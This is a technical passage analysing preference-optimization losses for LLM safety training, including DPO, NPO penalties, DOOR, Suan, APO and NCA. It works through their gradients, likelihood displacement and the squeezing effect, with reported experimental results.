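Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some values of s satisfy both conditions. In the example with "No" and "Never", these values lie between 0.33 and 0.67, so DPO's own push is already too strong and a penalty moves s further out of range. If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive s satisfies both conditions.

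A penalty is the right correction when DPO would make both responses more likely, because s = 1 is then too weak. Yuan and colleagues observed this in one training run on TL;DR, where the probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both tended to rise. In that situation, a moderate penalty can make the harmful response less likely while the preferred one still becomes more likely. This is an advantage over a margin-only loss, which can allow the harmful response to become more likely, the failure that matters most for safety.

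The opposite failure, in which both responses become less likely, seems to be more common. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, so the probabilities of both responses fall. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers when discussing DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. Where that happens, a penalty on the harmful response lowers the preferred one's probability further.

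The inner product also depends on the kind of safe answer in the data. Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that it grows as the two responses share more tokens. A curt refusal shares few tokens with a harmful answer, while a careful answer that engages with the diary problem may share many with response B. A penalty may therefore lower the probability of the helpful safe answers that a developer would rather have more than it lowers the probability of curt refusals. However, these calculations cover a single pair and a single step, and training on thousands of pairs could change the result in either direction.

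### Tracking the preferred response in safety training

The most direct measurement on safety data comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa, who trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan. During training, they tracked how far the likelihood of the preferred responses moved from its value under the reference model. It showed a "pronounced decline" under DPO and SafeDPO, but not under Suan, which adds a term that pulls the likelihoods of both the preferred and the harmful responses back towards their reference values.

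Cherednichenko and Klypa did their supervised training on Alpaca, a separate set of general instructions, then ran one epoch on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with pairs built from the safety labels. The decline in the preferred responses' probability therefore can't be explained by earlier supervised training on those responses, which would have made some decline unsurprising. Safe and unsafe responses are evidently not always different enough to keep the safe one's probability from falling. One reason could be that many safe responses in this dataset are ordinary answers to the same question, not refusals.

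The evidence is limited because Cherednichenko and Klypa show this curve for only one of the eight models they trained. They trained small adapters on a model compressed to 4 bits and used each baseline's published default settings. SafeDPO is also a margin-only loss, so the comparison shows that relabelled pairs and a larger required margin did not protect the preferred response, but it does not test absolute penalties. A direct test would train DPO with and without an NPO term on the same pairs and plot u_w for both.

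A developer who plots only the mean of u_w could also miss a group of prompts on which the preferred answer's likelihood has collapsed. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) examines the whole distribution of length-normalized likelihoods in Llama-2-7B. On test data, its SafeDPO baseline had heavy tails for both preferred and rejected responses, so some responses ended up far from the typical value.

Other experiments approach the question from the opposite side, by weakening the push against the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies u_l in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1. In the version that looks at the whole response, the gate is

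g = σ( 50 · (s̄ − 0.10) )

where s̄ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when s̄ is 0.2, one half at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.05, so the push fades once a response has become improbable. A small g also keeps the margin inside the loss from growing as fast. The pair therefore keeps more of its weight, and the preferred response continues to get an upward push.

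The table shows average changes in log-probability, in nats, for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The values in the rejected column were calculated from the reported margins. Cal-DPO adds a term that calibrates the rewards to fixed targets. DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
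|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| DPO with gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Every method that kept the preferred response near or above its starting point also pushed the rejected one down far less. The formula for s predicts this, and it is a drawback for safety. In a harmful response of 200 tokens, a fall of 26.4 nats makes each token about 12% less likely on average, while a fall of 7.3 nats makes it only about 4% less likely. The model is very small, though, and larger models may allow a better balance.

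### ACPO and the opposite kind of asymmetry

*ACPO*, short for Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, also weakens the rejected side, in models that answer questions about images. Its name suggests a relative of the safety penalties, but its asymmetry works in the other direction. The loss is

L = −log σ( u_w − α · u_l ), with α = (u_w − τ) / u_l

where τ is a target margin equal to 0.1 times the number of tokens in the two responses together. The method keeps α between 0.3 and 0.95 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The push on the preferred response has a factor of 1, and the push on the rejected one a factor of α.

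Suppose the two responses have 50 tokens in total, so τ is 5. At (2, −2) the margin is 4, below the target, and α stays at its upper limit of 0.95, which is almost plain DPO. At (2, −5) the margin exceeds the target and α is 0.6. At (2, −10) α is 0.3. Once the pair is far enough apart, the loss largely stops lowering the rejected response's probability. A safety penalty, by contrast, adds to the downward pressure on a harmful response and would make the factor on that response greater than 1.

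The main experiments trained InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 private preference pairs. Some of the rejected answers began with the opening of the preferred answer and continued from there, so the two shared much of their text. Lowering the probability of one response is most likely to lower the other's when they overlap like this. DPO ended with u_w at about +2 and u_l at about −25, while ACPO ended with u_w near +10 and u_l near −20, a slightly larger margin. Since β was 0.1, the preferred responses ended about 80 nats higher under ACPO than under DPO, and the rejected ones fell about 50 nats less.

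Under DPO, the preferred responses became less likely than at their earlier peak but stayed more likely than before training, since a value of +2 is still above the reference model. The paper overstates this result by calling it a collapse of both likelihoods, and it is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The effect on behaviour was still measurable. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO.

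The constraint may not work as described. For two answers of 100 tokens each, τ is 20, and at a margin of 20 the DPO weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training on that pair has practically stopped before α begins to shrink. Most of the benefit probably comes from the short answers in the training data, such as multiple-choice letters and words read from an image.

The result is encouraging for safety in one respect, because a limited penalty can still make a response unlikely. At u_l = −20, the log-probability of the rejected responses was still about 200 nats below its starting point. But these responses were mistaken descriptions and badly formatted answers, and a model trained this way against a harmful plan might still produce reworded versions of it.

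### Whether the fall matters if the answers stay safe

A defender of safety penalties can reply that the model does not need to produce response A word for word. If its sampled answers are safe, a lower u_w may only reflect a change of wording. Cherednichenko and Klypa's results give this some support, since DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest methods in their tests despite the decline in Gemma-2.

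The reply is right that u_w alone does not establish harm, but it is a weaker argument against measuring u_w, because safe samples cover only the prompts that someone has tested. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, probability shifted from refusals to compliance even as the loss improved. A safe answer to a harmless question can also be unhelpful. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that models trained with the same two methods refused more harmless requests, and they connect this with drift from the reference model. That is plausible, but Suan differs from DPO in more than its control of drift, so their comparison does not isolate the cause.

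The margin cannot settle this question either way. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the margin reached 1.0 and the model ranked almost all the training pairs correctly, but the answers it generated did not change at all. A margin of 1 is small, and DPO still gives a pair with that margin about half its starting weight. The ranking became almost perfect long before the probabilities had moved enough to change the model's behaviour.

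Separate curves of u_w and u_l are more informative if they cover both training and held-out prompts and show the spread as well as the mean. It also helps to record the lowest token log-ratio in each preferred response, since Im and colleagues traced much of the displacement to a few outlying tokens. To see where the probability went, a developer can write a few extra responses to each test prompt before training and score them at every checkpoint. For the diary prompt, these might be a reworded version of A, a bare refusal, and advice to look for the key in the sister's schoolbag. If A becomes less likely while its reworded version becomes more likely, the change is benign. If the schoolbag answer becomes more likely, the penalty has only shifted probability to another harmful response. If the refusal becomes more likely on a question that deserved an answer, the model has become safer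 but less useful. Developers still need to sample answers, because they can't anticipate everything a model might write instead.

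## Joining the penalty to a support for the preferred response

To keep the preferred response's probability from falling, a developer has to reward that probability directly. Several losses do this with a support term that depends only on the preferred response. They differ in when the support term weakens, whether they penalize the harmful response separately, and what data they require.

### A supervised term beside DPO

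The simplest support is the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, added to DPO:

L = −log σ(u_w − u_l) − λ · log π_θ(y_w | x)

where λ sets the strength of the support. The DPO part widens the margin and fades as the margin grows. The supervised part always favours a more likely preferred response, and its slope with respect to that response's log-probability stays at λ. With β at 0.1, DPO's own upward push on the preferred log-probability is 0.05 at the start, so a λ of 0.05 doubles it. At a margin of 5, DPO's push has shrunk to 0.0007, and the supervised term is about 75 times as strong. By then, training on the pair is almost the same as fine-tuning on the preferred response.

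Neither the DPO loss nor the supervised term is an absolute penalty on the harmful response. The supervised term can even weaken DPO's push against that response, because raising u_w widens the margin between the preferred and harmful responses.

The support also makes a wrong ranking more harmful. If response B ranks first in the diary pair because it is more helpful, the supervised term trains the model to reproduce B word for word. Developers therefore need to reorder such pairs by safety label, as SafeDPO does, before they add the support.

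In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tracked the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses during training with such a term. Yuan trained small adapters on Qwen3.5-4B with 549 preference pairs about company filings, repeating the run with eight random seeds. Both β and λ were 0.5, and the loss used each response's average log-probability per token instead of the total. By the end, this average rose by 0.05 nats for the preferred responses and fell by 14.2 nats for the rejected ones, making each rejected token over a million times less likely on average.

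Yuan attributes at least 96% of the margin to the fall in the rejected responses. That share is weak evidence that the support worked, because a probability cannot exceed one. If the tokens of a preferred response start at an average probability of 0.4, their log-probability can rise by only 0.9 nats, so a gap of 14 nats has to come almost entirely from the rejected responses. The preferred responses did not become less likely, which is more informative, but Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term, so something else may have kept them steady. The final margin was about 7 on the compressed model used in training, but about 3 when the same adapters ran on the uncompressed model.

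Supporting the preferred responses did not protect the model's other abilities equally. Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. Accuracy hardly changed on extracting details from a passage (from 97.5% to about 97%), but it fell from 98.8% to 95.2% on writing tool calls and from 93.8% to 63.6% on sorting queries into five categories. The preference data included tool calls but no sorting. More than a quarter of the loss on sorting had appeared by step 20, when the margin was still below 1, so a large margin cannot be the whole cause. DPO's push on the preferred response, its push on the rejected response, or the supervised term could have caused the loss, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

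### Support measured against the reference model

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds support only when the preferred response has dropped below its starting probability. Its loss is

L = −log σ( u_w − u_l − λ · max(0, −u_w) ).

If u_w is zero or higher, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If u_w is negative, the expression inside σ becomes (1 + λ) · u_w − u_l, and the push on the preferred response is 1 + λ times the push on the rejected one. When u_w = −4 and u_l = −6, DPO has a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive has −18 inside σ, so its weight is almost 1.

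The weakness is that the extra term sits inside the margin, so a large fall in the rejected response's probability can offset it. Suppose the log-ratios to the reference model, scaled by β, are −1 for the preferred response and −20 for the rejected one. With λ = 5, the expression inside σ is 14 and training has practically stopped, although with β = 0.1 the preferred response is still 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

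Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, place the support outside the margin. Their method is for models that answer questions about images, and one of its terms is

−log σ(u_w − δ)

where δ is an anchor value, zero by default. The term is the mirror image of the absolute penalty −log σ(−u_h). With δ at zero, its upward push is one half at the start, approaches one if the preferred response falls, and fades as the response rises. Wang and colleagues describe the term as forcing the preferred response's reward above the anchor. It does not guarantee this, but it makes a fall expensive. They add that developers can anchor the rejected response in the opposite direction. With both anchors at zero, the text part of the loss becomes

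L = −log σ(u_w − u_l) − log σ(u_w) − log σ(−u_l).

This loss combines DPO with a support term for the preferred response and an absolute penalty on the rejected one. With the preferred response at 0 and the rejected response at −5, the loss is 0.71. If both values fall by 5, it rises to 5.01. Without the support term, the same fall would lower the loss from 0.013 to 0.007.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, models trained with MDPO described objects that were not in the picture less often than models trained with DPO. MDPO also trains the model to prefer the original image to a cropped one for the same answer, so the anchor may account for only part of the improvement.

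### Labels instead of pairs

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without pairs. Each response has a label, desirable or undesirable, and its own loss:

L = λ_D · [ 1 − σ(u − z) ] for a desirable response

L = λ_U · [ 1 − σ(z − u) ] for an undesirable response

z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, and no gradient passes through it. The two weights let a developer emphasize one kind of response, for instance by raising λ_U for harmful ones. If both responses to a prompt are unsafe, KTO can penalize both.

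KTO pushes a harmful response down hardest when u equals z, where the slope of σ is one quarter, and the push fades as u moves away from z in either direction. If a harmful response has risen 5 above z, the downward push is only 0.007 · λ_U, compared with 0.99 under −log σ(−u) at u = 5. Raising λ_U strengthens the push everywhere but does not change where it fades. The fading limits the damage from wrong labels, since training gives little weight to a response that the model rates very differently from the annotator, but it is a drawback when the response is dangerous and correctly labelled.

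D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that KTO pushes desirable responses above their starting probability because z cannot be negative. But an undesirable response can be below z and still be above its starting probability.

### When the preferred response is worse than the model's own

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues question whether training should always make the preferred response more likely. If the preferred response scores 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, but the model already writes answers that score 9, supporting the preferred response would make the model worse. This may be common, since they estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback dataset.

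Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) therefore comes in two versions:

L_zero = −σ(u_w) + σ(u_l)

L_down = σ(u_w) − σ(u_w − u_l)

APO-zero independently raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both pushes start at one quarter and shrink as the probability moves away from its starting value in either direction, as in KTO. APO-down is for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own. Its first term lowers the probability of the preferred response, and its second widens the margin between the two responses, so the rejected one should fall further. At the start, the two terms cancel for the preferred response, leaving only the push against the rejected one. At (0, −2), where the rejected response has fallen and the preferred one has not moved, the preferred response has a downward push of 0.145.

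D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Preferred answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's light revisions of the model's own answers | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
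| The better of two answers by the model itself | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Answers by other, mostly weaker models | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The first and last rows fit the theory well, but the rule did not cover every case. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, ordinary supervised training on them did better than DPO or either version of APO.

On held-out pairs, APO-zero left both the preferred and the rejected responses more likely than DPO or APO-down did. Supporting the preferred response therefore seems to keep the probability of the rejected one somewhat higher too, a drawback that a safety developer has to weigh.

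Preferred responses can be weak in safety data too. Small Llama-family models wrote the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, and a current chat model may already give a kinder and more useful reply to the diary question than response A. Supporting A would then make the worse reply more likely. APO-down avoids this by lowering the probability of A as well, but then nothing keeps the safe answer likely. It may be better to support safe responses that the model itself has written.

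### A finite target for the preferred response

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which Huayu Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits how far the preferred response rises. For a pair, its loss is

L = −log σ(u_w) − ½ · log σ(−u_w) − ½ · log σ(−u_l).

The first term raises the probability of the preferred response, and the second lowers it. They balance when σ(u_w) is two thirds, at u_w = log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the preferred response is then roughly 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The third term is the absolute penalty at half strength, and it keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response, but with a steadily weaker push.

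The table compares the upward push on the preferred response under four kinds of support. A negative value is a downward push. The supervised term uses β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

| Support | u_w = −5 | u_w = 0 | u_w = 0.69 | u_w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anchor, −log σ(u_w) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| APO-zero | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| NCA | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.49 |

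The first column matters most for likelihood displacement. If updates on other pairs have driven a preferred response down to −5, the anchor and NCA push it back up strongly. APO-zero hardly acts on it at that point, so it is poorly suited to reversing a fall, though it can prevent one.

An experiment in speech synthesis suggests that these losses do keep the preferred response from becoming less likely. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, a model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred responses were human recordings and the rejected ones were the model's own speech. With β at 0.1, the log-probability of the recordings fell by 0.35 nats per token under DPO, but rose by 0.08 under APO-zero and 0.03 under NCA. One would expect a smaller gain under NCA because its target is finite. Nearly all of the model's original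 outputs became less likely under every loss.

Vu and colleagues also reduced β to 0.01, which lets the probabilities move much further. Under DPO, the share of words that a transcriber got wrong rose from 4.6% to 29.8%. Under APO-zero and NCA it stayed below 3.8%, slightly better than before training. APO-zero lowered the log-probability of the model's original outputs by 9.2 nats per token, which was more than a reweighted version of DPO did, yet that version had an error rate of 25.6%. So the probability of rejected responses can fall drastically while the output stays good, at least in speech. The support for the preferred response may not be the reason, because in some of their other experiments the recordings became more likely but the speech became harder to understand.

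### DOOR: refusal training with an NPO penalty

The closest match to a safety penalty with its own support is Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. It contains no margin:

L_DOOR = −log π_θ( y_w | x, first k tokens of y_h ) − (2/β) · log σ(−u_h)

The first term is supervised training on a safe response, which in these experiments is a refusal. Training picks a random number k, starts the model's answer with the first k tokens of the harmful response, and teaches the model to continue with the refusal. In the diary example, the answer might begin "You could look for the key", and the model would learn to stop there and decline to help. The second term is the NPO loss on the harmful response.

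Once an answer has started harmfully, the most likely continuation is often more harmful text. If refusals appear only at the start of answers in the training data, the model gets little training in switching to one partway through. The two terms reinforce each other at these points. For example, after "You could look for the key", the NPO term makes "in her desk" less likely and the supervised term makes a refusal more likely.

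Zhao and colleagues also add a retain loss on harmless instructions. The total loss is α · L_DOOR + (1 − α) · L_retain, with α = 0.2.

### How DOOR's gradient differs from DPO's

DPO uses one weight to scale the gradients for both responses, while DOOR uses a separate weight for each. The table shows the slope of each loss with respect to the log-probability of the response, before multiplying by α and with β set to 0.5, as in the experiments.

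| (u_w, u_h) | DPO, either response | DOOR, safe response | DOOR, harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −5) | 0.003 | 1 | 0.013 |
| (−5, −10) | 0.003 | 1 | 0.00009 |

At (5, 0), where DPO's gradient is almost zero, DOOR still pushes down the probability of the harmful response at full strength. At (−5, −10), it still pushes up the probability of the safe response. DOOR's gradient therefore counteracts both failures that a loss based only on the margin allows.

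Zhao and colleagues claim a second advantage. They consider one-token responses without the harmful beginning, for which the direction of a DOOR update is

∇s_w − W · ∇s_h − (1 − W) · E[∇s]

where s_w and s_h are the model's scores for the two responses and E[∇s] is the average gradient over everything the model might answer. W is the NPO weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r the probability of the harmful response relative to the reference model. The last part lowers the scores of all answers in proportion to their probability. DPO has no such part, because it cancels between the two responses. Zhao and colleagues expect it to help on unfamiliar prompts, where DPO could raise an answer that nobody included in the data.

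The argument is weaker than it looks because the printed gradient omits the factor 2 in W, which makes the coefficient of the last part one half at the start of training. The paper's own loss requires that factor. With it, the coefficient starts at zero and approaches one only as the probability of the harmful response approaches zero. In that limit, the update is exactly the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the safe response. Any benefit comes from the supervised term, not from combining it with NPO.

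The same calculation qualifies their statement that the safe response's learning rate is always 1. When the harmful response's probability is near zero, the net push on the safe response's score is one minus the safe response's probability. The push therefore shrinks toward zero as the safe response becomes certain, which is desirable because little is left to learn by then.

### Data and results for DOOR

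Zhao and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs. They used 400 harmful requests from the benchmarks SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The original chat model wrote the safe responses, so the preferred answers were no worse than the model's own. The harmful responses came from a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply with such requests, so they probably resemble what the model could write. People checked every pair. The retain data were 400 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

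The main experiments compared DOOR with DPO, NPO alone and supervised refusal training alone, with and without the harmful beginnings. Models trained with DOOR resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with DPO in most tests. The advantage was clearest when an answer had already started harmfully, and small or absent in longer conversations.

Supervised training with harmful beginnings accounts for much of this advantage. Without any penalty on the harmful response, it did much better than DPO on answers that had started harmfully. Adding the NPO term improved results further in most tests, usually modestly, and worsened them slightly in one. Training on harmful beginnings helped every method Zhao and colleagues tried, but it helped DPO less than it helped the supervised methods.

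After a harmful beginning, DPO made the safe training responses less likely than they were under the original model, while the methods with a supervised term made them much more likely. This is likelihood displacement on safety data, and direct evidence that a support term can prevent it. The measurement used only training examples.

HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, gives some idea of the cost to general ability. W-DOOR is a version of DOOR with token weights.

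| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7% | 53.6% |
| Supervised refusals | 56.4% | 51.3% |
| DPO | 56.4% | 47.8% |
| DOOR | 56.5% | 50.4% |
| W-DOOR | 57.3% | 50.7% |

DPO did the most damage to Gemma but matched supervised training on Llama. The NPO term seems to have lowered Gemma's score by about one point and left Llama's unchanged. Most of the robustness gain came in the first epoch. General ability also dropped in that epoch, then gradually recovered, perhaps because the retain loss had more influence later.

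The experiments don't test an obvious alternative, DPO with a supervised term and the same harmful beginnings. Without it, we can't tell whether penalizing the harmful response separately works better than using a margin once the preferred response has support. Representation Rerouting, a method that changes how a model represents harmful content internally, did better than DOOR on Llama in three of the four kinds of test. Its training data resembled one of the test sets, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage.

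### Token weights in W-DOOR

A refusal contains many words that have little to do with refusing. W-DOOR concentrates the supervised term on the tokens that matter most, such as "cannot". The weight of the safe response's token at position t is

w_t = [ π*(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ]^(1/τ)

where both probabilities depend on the text so far, and π* is a model that already favours safe answers. Zhao and colleagues use a DPO-trained model for this, and set τ to 5. A token that is 32 times as likely under π* as under the reference model then has a weight of 2, and one that is 32 times less likely has a weight of one half. The full loss is

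L_W-DOOR = Σ_t [ −w_t · log π_θ(y_w,t) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log [ π_θ(y_h,t) / π_ref(y_h,t) ] ) ]

with y_w,t and y_h,t for the tokens of the two responses at position t.

W-DOOR was the more robust of the two versions in most tests. Its results changed little when Zhao and colleagues varied the weighting by trying other values of τ, a σ function in place of the power, and a model trained to comply with harmful requests in place of π_ref. Without the harmful beginnings, however, the weights mostly failed to single out meaningful refusal words.

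W-DOOR also lowered the probability of later harmful tokens much further than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights play down words that safe and harmful answers share, so that the supervised term interferes less with the penalty. Their formula allows another explanation. DOOR applies NPO to the harmful response as a whole, and with β at 0.5, NPO nearly stops pushing the probability down once the log-probability of the whole response has fallen by 10 nats. In a response of 200 tokens, each token is then only about 5% less likely on average. W-DOOR, as written, applies NPO to each token separately, so it keeps pushing a token's probability down until that token's own log-probability has fallen by about 10 nats. This difference alone could explain the stronger forgetting. Testing DOOR with a token-by-token penalty and no weights would show whether it does.

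### Suan's limit on both responses

Zhao and colleagues found that their most robust models had moved furthest from the original on harmful prompts, and they conclude that robustness requires such a shift. Suan, the method of Cherednichenko and Klypa, is a bet in the other direction. Its loss pulls both responses back towards the reference model:

L = −log σ( log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ · log [ π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ] )

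where the sum covers both responses. Here β is the strength of the pull and does not scale the preference term, and τ is a margin constant that they set to 1.

The preference term compares the responses' actual probabilities, not how much they have changed since the start of training. If the preferred response is already 10 nats more likely than the harmful one, the weight is about 0.00002 and training barely changes the pair. DPO would start the same pair with a weight of one half. Cherednichenko and Klypa intend this, to avoid further training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. But longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, so a curt refusal will often be more likely than a long harmful answer before training begins, and Suan then does little to make that answer less likely. SafeDPO subtracts Δ inside σ, which requires a larger gap, while Suan adds τ, which allows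 a smaller one.

The second term is zero when a response is as likely as it was before training. Its slope is β(σ(log-ratio) − ½), which pushes the response's probability back toward its starting value and never exceeds β/2 in size. The more common choice, a squared penalty on the log-ratio, has a slope that keeps growing as the probability moves further, so it can come to dominate training. At a log-ratio of −100, the slope of half the squared log-ratio is 100 in size, compared with ½ for Suan's term before multiplying by β.

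The two terms balance early. If β is 0.1 and the responses can move independently, the pull on a harmful response whose probability has fallen a long way is close to 0.05. The preference push drops below that once the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the harmful one (a gap of 2 nats). SafeDPO, with its main settings, keeps at least half its weight until the gap between the log-ratios reaches 100 nats. DPO, NCA and DOOR weaken their push on the harmful response as it becomes less likely, but only Suan reverses it.

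This is a limitation for safety because the term protects a harmful response as much as a good one. It seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since across eight models Suan was much safer than supervised training or IPO and nearly as safe as DPO. On Llama-3.1, raising β in Suan steadily kept the model closer to the reference, while changing β in DPO or SafeDPO had no predictable effect on drift. Moderate changes to the model may be enough for the direct requests in these tests. Zhao and colleagues saw a benefit from larger changes under deliberate attacks, which Cherednichenko and Klypa leave for future work.

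### Which losses can use unsafe pairs

When both responses in a pair are unsafe ("doubly unsafe" in the table), a separate penalty can use both, but the support still needs a safe answer to the same prompt. DOOR has the original model write a refusal, which is easy for a model that usually refuses.

| Loss | What pushes the harmful response down | What holds the preferred response up | Unpaired or doubly unsafe data |
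|---|---|---|---|
| DPO plus supervised term | The margin | A constant push | Neither |
| DPO-Positive | The margin | An extra push below the reference level | Neither |
| DPO plus two anchors | The margin and an absolute penalty | A push that fades as the response rises | Penalty can use both |
| KTO | A penalty that is strongest at z | A push that is strongest at z | Both |
| APO-zero | A penalty that is strongest at the reference level | A push that is strongest at the reference level | Penalty can use both |
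| APO-down | The margin | Nothing; the loss lowers it | Neither |
| NCA | An absolute penalty at half strength | A pull towards u_w = log 2 | Penalty can use both |
| DOOR | NPO on the whole response | Supervised training, also after harmful beginnings | Penalty can use both |
| W-DOOR | NPO on each token | The same, with token weights | Penalty can use both |
| Suan | The margin between actual log-probabilities | The margin, and a pull towards the reference level | Neither |

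## Degenerate text and where the removed probability goes

A support term raises the probability of one safe answer and a penalty lowers the probability of one harmful answer, but a model can write an enormous number of other things. Some of the probability that training removes can go to text that hardly counts as an answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the example "The capital of China is the capital of China is the capital", and also lists ungrammatical replies and replies made up of stock disclaimers.

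Degeneration shows up as repetition or gibberish in a model's output, or as lower scores on tests of general ability. Likelihood displacement can happen in a model that still writes well. Refusal is also a separate problem, because a model can refuse in fluent sentences. Safety benchmarks can hide these differences. A model that writes gibberish may look very safe on a test that counts harmful answers, because it gives no usable instructions for a crime.

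Fluency is also hard to measure with a single number. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so it detects gibberish but can miss repetition, which is very predictable. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) also measured how varied the responses were, to check that repetition did not explain the drop in toxicity.

### The squeezing effect

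Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that repetition can arise from the way a model converts scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

To make a token h less likely, training moves every score against the gradient of log π_h. With step size η, the changes are

Δz_h = −η · (1 − π_h), and Δz_i = η · π_i for every other token i.

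The score of h falls, and every other score rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the token that was already most likely gets the largest boost. The probabilities must still add up to one, so a token gains only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average. For a small step, that means

π_i > Σ_j π_j² − π_h.

The sum is close to one when one token has nearly all the probability. If the model is already confident and h is unlikely, few tokens exceed this threshold, and often only the most likely one does.

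Suppose the model can give only four responses to the diary prompt, each a single token. Response A, the advice to ask the sister what is wrong, has a probability of 0.20, and a reworded version of A has 0.09. Response B, the advice to look for the key, has 0.01, and a fourth response has the remaining 0.70. The table shows the first-order changes in log-probability for a step with η = 1.

| | Most likely response | A | A reworded | B |
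|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pushing down B | +0.17 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −1.52 |
| Pushing down the most likely response | −0.14 | +0.36 | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| DPO, A over B | −0.19 | +0.81 | −0.19 | −1.19 |

Lowering B's probability raises only that of the most likely response. An exact calculation gives new probabilities of 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely response gains ten percentage points, although B had only one to lose, and nearly all of the gain comes from the two versions of good advice. If the most likely response is a curt refusal, the model will refuse more often. If it is advice to look in the sister's schoolbag, penalizing B makes another harmful plan more likely.

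Pushing down the most likely response has the opposite effect, because every other response gains.

Ren and Sutherland prove, for a simple model with one-token outputs, that penalizing a token makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the other tokens more likely. They also describe trends that they don't prove. Among the other tokens, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. This shift tends to be stronger when the model is more confident or when the penalized token is less likely to begin with.

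The squeeze disappears in the DPO row because pushing A up lowers the other scores in proportion to their probabilities, and pushing B down raises them by the same amounts. The two effects cancel exactly only while both responses share the same preceding text. After the first word where A and B differ, the model predicts their next tokens from different texts, and some of the squeeze can return. With a separate penalty on B, such as NPO, nothing cancels the effect of pushing B down, even at the first word, unless the loss also includes a support term of similar strength.

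### Measurements in Pythia and Qwen models

To see where the probability goes in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained six small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the training pairs, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of both responses, good answers to other questions, and random English sentences.

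During DPO, all of these responses became less likely, and paraphrases of the preferred responses lost probability faster than the preferred responses themselves. This counts against the benign explanation of displacement, in which a good answer loses probability to a reworded version of itself. It does not rule it out, because the models treated everything ChatGPT had written as similar regardless of meaning, and a paraphrase in the model's own style might have gained probability.

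Ren and Sutherland found that the removed probability went to the tokens the model considered most likely. They took the most likely token at each position in a preferred response and summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. This was faster than the rise in the log-probability of the preferred responses during ordinary supervised training, from −130 to −90.

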